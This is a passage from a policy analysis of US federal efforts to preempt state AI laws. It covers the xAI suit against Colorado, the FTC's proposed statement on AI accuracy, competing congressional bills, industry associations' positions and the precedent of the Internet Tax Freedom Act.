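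The court has not decided any of these claims. xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked it to pause the case, and on 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement until a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. His order also protected companies from penalties for any violations up to 14 days after that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) attributes the pause to the likelihood that Colorado would replace the act, not to the merits of the case. Jung counted the order as a win for the Justice Department and wrote that the court had "fully blocked" enforcement, although Weiser had agreed to the pause.

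Colorado replaced the act in May, which may have made some or all of the claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the litigation was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. The order gave xAI until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to request its injunction and amend its complaint. Colorado scheduled a hearing on its proposed rules for 26 October, so xAI's deadline may not have passed by early December.

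### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

Trump's order also told the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed answer, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 7 July.

The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The commission reasons that people expect an AI system to pursue the aims they give it, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward an ideological goal may be deceiving them, and obeying a state law is no defence. In its announcement, the FTC called a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that a state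 law gives way because it conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never explicitly said it should. The commission has the same concern about Colorado's replacement law, because developers who fear liability for discrimination by their customers might alter their models' outputs.

The weak point is that Section 5 forbids deception, and Colorado does not require companies to deceive anyone. A company could adjust its model and tell users so. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that state duties on transparency or discrimination can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. The commission could reply that a state law may also be preempted if it obstructs a federal law's purpose, and that companies would struggle to disclose some changes fully. No court has tested this theory.

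NetChoice wants preemption, but in its comments of 31 July it argued that non-binding guidance could not provide it. Section 5 has no clause expressly displacing state law, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. A company that relied on such guidance could face federal scrutiny for doing what a state required, and state penalties if it stopped. NetChoice added that even the Justice Department had not argued preemption in the Colorado case.

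The report to Congress that NetChoice requested under Section 6(f) of the FTC Act would also document the burdens on developers and recommend a federal standard that expressly preempts state law. Until Congress acted, NetChoice wanted a safe harbour from Section 5 for companies that obey state law in good faith and clearly disclose that they do so. It reasoned that consumers expect companies to follow public laws, so compliance does not deceive them. The safe harbour is a sensible protection for NetChoice's members, but the reasoning behind it undermines the commission's theory. If obeying Colorado's law is not deceptive, the law does not conflict with the ban on deception, and Section 5 has little to preempt.

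Opponents of preemption reached the same conclusion about the commission's authority. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, wrote that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the commission not to adopt the statement, partly because they thought it was based on a misunderstanding of how state and federal consumer protection laws interact. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, and no final version is known.

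## Would the associations void laws already passed, such as Colorado's?

A federal ban on enforcing state AI laws would block those already passed, while a ban only on adopting new ones would leave existing laws in force. The federal proposals since 2025 have differed on this point. None of the five associations is known to have said outright whether it favors exempting existing laws, so their positions must mostly be inferred from the proposals they backed.

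### What each proposal would do to existing laws

The simplest proposal was the House's 2025 moratorium, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The main exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI like other technology. The moratorium would have covered laws already passed as well as new ones, so Colorado could not have enforced its AI Act until 2035.

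The June 2026 draft would also have applied to existing laws, such as California's on training data, but only those that target the development of AI models. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a ban on "crafting or enforcing" such laws.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear about existing laws. Under section 9(b) of the bill, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, audits or incident reporting. The bill does not define "new". It could mean obligations created after the federal act, in which case California's SB 53 would survive and "enforce" would only stop states from applying laws they pass afterwards. Or it could mean obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case California could not enforce the parts of SB 53 that require more than the federal act does.

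The sponsors seem to have intended the clause to cover existing laws. In its July summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan wrote that the clause was aimed at "closely related" state statutes and gave three examples: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill exempts several kinds of state law, such as protections for minors and rules on state purchasing, but it does not list an exemption for laws passed before a certain date. Still, judges give a sponsor's summary much less weight than the text, so California would have a respectable argument for keeping its law.

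The clause may also remove some state rules without replacing them. Its section on incident reporting covers safety and security incidents involving any "AI model", but the federal duty to report applies only to developers of the most advanced models. A state could therefore lose a rule that requires smaller developers to report thefts of their models.

Under the floor in Trahan's November revision, a state law would survive if it protected people more than the bill does, regardless of when it was passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear who would decide this. It is also unclear how they would compare the laws. If a state demanded faster accident reports than the federal act but no audits, a court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or duty by duty.

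The table shows how each proposal would affect two existing laws. Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, mostly regulates businesses that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, and SB 53 regulates developers of advanced models.

| Proposal | California's SB 53 | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | No enforcement for ten years |
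| June 2026 draft | Probably no enforcement for three years | Duties on deployers stand; duties on developers in doubt |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Depends on the meaning of "new"; the sponsors meant to reach it | Stands |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stands where it is more protective | Stands |

The FRONTIER Act would not void Colorado's law because the three fields mainly concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An unfair job rejection falls far below that threshold. Of the four proposals, only the 2025 moratorium would have stopped Colorado from regulating employers and lenders that use AI.

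### Where the associations stand

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) and NetChoice all backed that moratorium. In its June 2025 letter, the Chamber supported a ban on "enforcement of state and local AI-specific regulations" and did not ask for an exception for laws already passed. Two Colorado groups, the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Vail Valley Partnership, also signed the letter. It doesn't mention Colorado's AI Act, but the signatories were asking Congress to suspend it. CTA likewise asked the Senate to preserve a moratorium on "enforcement". None of the three associations appears to have wanted an exemption for existing laws in 2025, though they might have accepted a bill that included one.

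CCIA's chief economist, Wagener, also supported a pause on state AI regulation, calling it sound policy in *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), published six days before the Senate vote. He complained about a maze of "proposed" state regulations but did not discuss laws already enacted. His argument that companies suffer when California, Texas, New York and Florida have different requirements applies to existing laws as much as new ones, so CCIA would probably prefer an override that covers both.

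CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has since described the goal more loosely. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on his debate with a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate on 1 December 2026. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said, and the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". He is not known to have accepted or rejected Trahan's floor, but by his own test, a floor would be acceptable only if few states went above it. Schruers also gave an example of conflicting duties, which CCIA's earlier papers had not done. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data they could use to do so. This is a real difficulty, but it comes from online safety and privacy law, and an override limited to AI developers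 might not fix it.

BSA has the most developed position. In *Preemption With Precision* (January 2026), BSA's Craig Albright proposed that when Congress sets a national approach on a specific AI issue, that approach should displace state laws on that issue but not on others. The proposal makes no exception for laws already passed, and Albright's example suggests he didn't intend one. He proposed a federal standard for the safety of advanced models, with a "safe harbor from state transparency obligations" for companies that meet it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the same subject, had already passed, so a company that met the federal standard could presumably stop complying with their transparency rules.

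Under BSA's principle, unlike the moratorium, Colorado's law on automated decisions would stand until Congress passed a rule on that issue. Albright wrote that state work on consumer protection, fraud and the workplace could continue to protect people. But BSA also wants a national standard on the use of AI, and if Congress passed one, the same principle would probably override Colorado's law.

### Colorado's two laws

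Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions on jobs, housing, loans and the like, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact, and tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Those people could correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review where feasible.

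The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Governor Jared Polis asking him to veto Colorado's AI bill. It complained that legislators had rushed it through without checking which harms existing law already covered, and that small businesses might stop using AI tools. The Chamber mainly objected to what the bill required, and mentioned a patchwork of state laws only briefly. No other state had a comparable law at the time for Colorado's to conflict with.

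Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill with reservations. It was to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 the court hearing xAI's lawsuit suspended enforcement, and on 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act before any company had to comply with it.

The new law drops the duty of care against discrimination and the impact assessments. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The remaining requirements mostly concern information and recourse. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), deployers must give notice when they use AI in an important decision and make specific disclosures if the outcome is bad for the person. That person can see and correct the data and have an opportunity for "meaningful human review". The Colorado Attorney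 General's Office must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is still unhappy with Colorado's law. In its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026), sent to the state's attorney general on 13 July, Jordan Crenshaw wrote that businesses could read the law more broadly than any comparable law "in the United States or globally". He asked for safe harbours for companies that already comply with California's rules on automated decisions, Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, or the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

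A safe harbour for companies that follow California's rules would directly address the patchwork. A national employer could use the same notices and reviews in California and Colorado, and applicants in Colorado would lose little, because California's rules also give people notice and information about automated decisions. But a safe harbour for following the NIST framework would remove much of what Colorado's law provides, because the framework is voluntary guidance on how an organisation should manage risk and doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to anything.

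Some of the Chamber's other requests would only narrow the law. Crenshaw wanted the rules to exclude credit underwriting that federal law already regulates. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it doesn't guarantee a human review. He also wanted the rules to judge human involvement by whether a person has the practical ability to override the AI, rather than by how often they do so. An employer whose managers review a tool's rankings but nearly always accept them could then fall outside the law.

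BSA and NetChoice also tried to shape the rules, filing *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) and *Comments for the Record on Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), respectively, on the same day. NetChoice told the attorney general that its members would be both developers and deployers under the law. After Colorado published proposed rules on 11 August, the Chamber responded again in Crenshaw's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026). CTA has no known public comment on either Colorado law. Associations that want Congress to displace state laws have good reason to improve those laws in the meantime, so they can take part without accepting them. Their participation does show that they can reduce some of the cost without Congress.

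CCIA had less success in Connecticut, where Governor Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI bill, even though the group had asked him to veto it. In the request, CCIA's state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress had frozen state lawmaking in 2025 but spared older laws, Connecticut could not have passed SB 5, while Colorado would have kept its stricter 2024 act.

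### Should older laws survive?

A good argument against grandfathering existing state laws is that a cutoff date protects whichever states legislated first, even if later states would have written better laws. Congress did something similar with sports betting in 1992, when it barred states from authorising it but let Nevada keep its sports books. States that expect a cutoff also have a reason to rush to pass laws before it. Companies would still have to comply with the early laws, which include some of the strictest.

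Exempting existing laws could also keep states from relaxing them. Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a milder one after two years of complaints. If Congress had grandfathered the first act and banned new ones, the replacement might have counted as a new law, and Colorado could have had to choose between the stricter act and none. Congress could avoid this by writing into the statute that states may amend a grandfathered law as long as they add no duties.

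The main argument against voiding these laws is that people would lose protections and get nothing in return. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties made this objection to the House moratorium, and in June, 260 state legislators from all fifty states also urged Congress to drop it. The objection is much weaker against a federal law that gives people the same protection than against a moratorium alone.

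Doug Fiefia, the Republican Utah legislator on the December panel, accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep their authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Keith reports that Fiefia also objected to a three-year override, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His division of authority is fairly close to the FRONTIER Act's, with one exception. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and the July version of the federal bill would probably block both requirements.

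A weaker reason companies might want to keep a state law is that they have already paid to comply with it. They cannot recover that money whether or not the law is voided, and voiding it would let them stop spending more. They would, however, lose their advantage over competitors that had not yet complied. Few companies in Colorado can have much of this advantage, since neither law has taken effect yet.

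Responding to the attorneys general, the Consumer Technology Association wrote in a June 2025 letter that states under a moratorium could still regulate deception, discrimination and safety risks, provided they did so in "technology-neutral ways". This is true. An employer that rejected women because of a biased hiring tool would still be breaking Colorado's civil rights law, and using AI to commit fraud would still be illegal.

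But general laws mostly punish harm after it happens, and the victim has to know about it. A rejected applicant who never learns that software ranked her low is unlikely to sue over it. Colorado's new law would give her the right to be told about the software and to ask for a human review, which civil rights law does not. No general state law requires a developer to publish its plans for preventing a catastrophe. CTA's answer therefore covers much of what the 2024 Colorado act prohibited, but little of what the 2026 law or SB 53 requires.

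States could keep their early laws and still reduce the differences between them. BSA noted in January that New York planned to amend its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53. If other states also align their laws, a company can comply with several of them through much the same work, but nothing obliges states to do so.

### The precedent of internet taxes

CCIA and CTA both cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a model for pausing state AI laws. The act barred state and local governments for three years from taxing internet access, singling out online commerce for taxes, or taxing it twice. In its 2025 article, CCIA credits the law with helping broadband spread from almost no American households in 1998 to more than 90%.

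The 1998 act contained a grandfather clause, which neither association mentions. It spared taxes on internet access that a state had generally imposed and actually enforced before 1 October 1998. Congress renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in February 2016, but let the remaining older taxes continue until 30 June 2020. Texas and Ohio were among the states that still had them in the final years. The growth that CCIA celebrates happened even though some of these taxes stayed in force for more than two decades. Following the act's model for AI would therefore mean sparing existing state laws, at least for a long transition.

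CCIA also tried to estimate what the act was worth. Wagener started with a 2014 study in which the Phoenix Center, a research group, found that state taxes raising broadband prices by 2.5% would reduce the number of connections by about five million. He calculated that losing those connections would have reduced GDP by about $48 billion in 2014. Like the Chamber's job estimates, this figure reflects the effect of the burden itself, not of differences between states.

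A tax on internet access raises the subscriber's bill and provides no particular protection in return, so the subscriber loses nothing directly when it is suspended. Suspending Colorado's law would save employers money, but applicants would lose their right to an explanation and a human review. CTA can fairly reply that the 1998 act left ordinary, neutral taxes in place, much as a moratorium would leave general consumer law in place. Congress first enacted the 1998 pause for three years and later made it permanent, so a temporary moratorium on state AI laws might also last.
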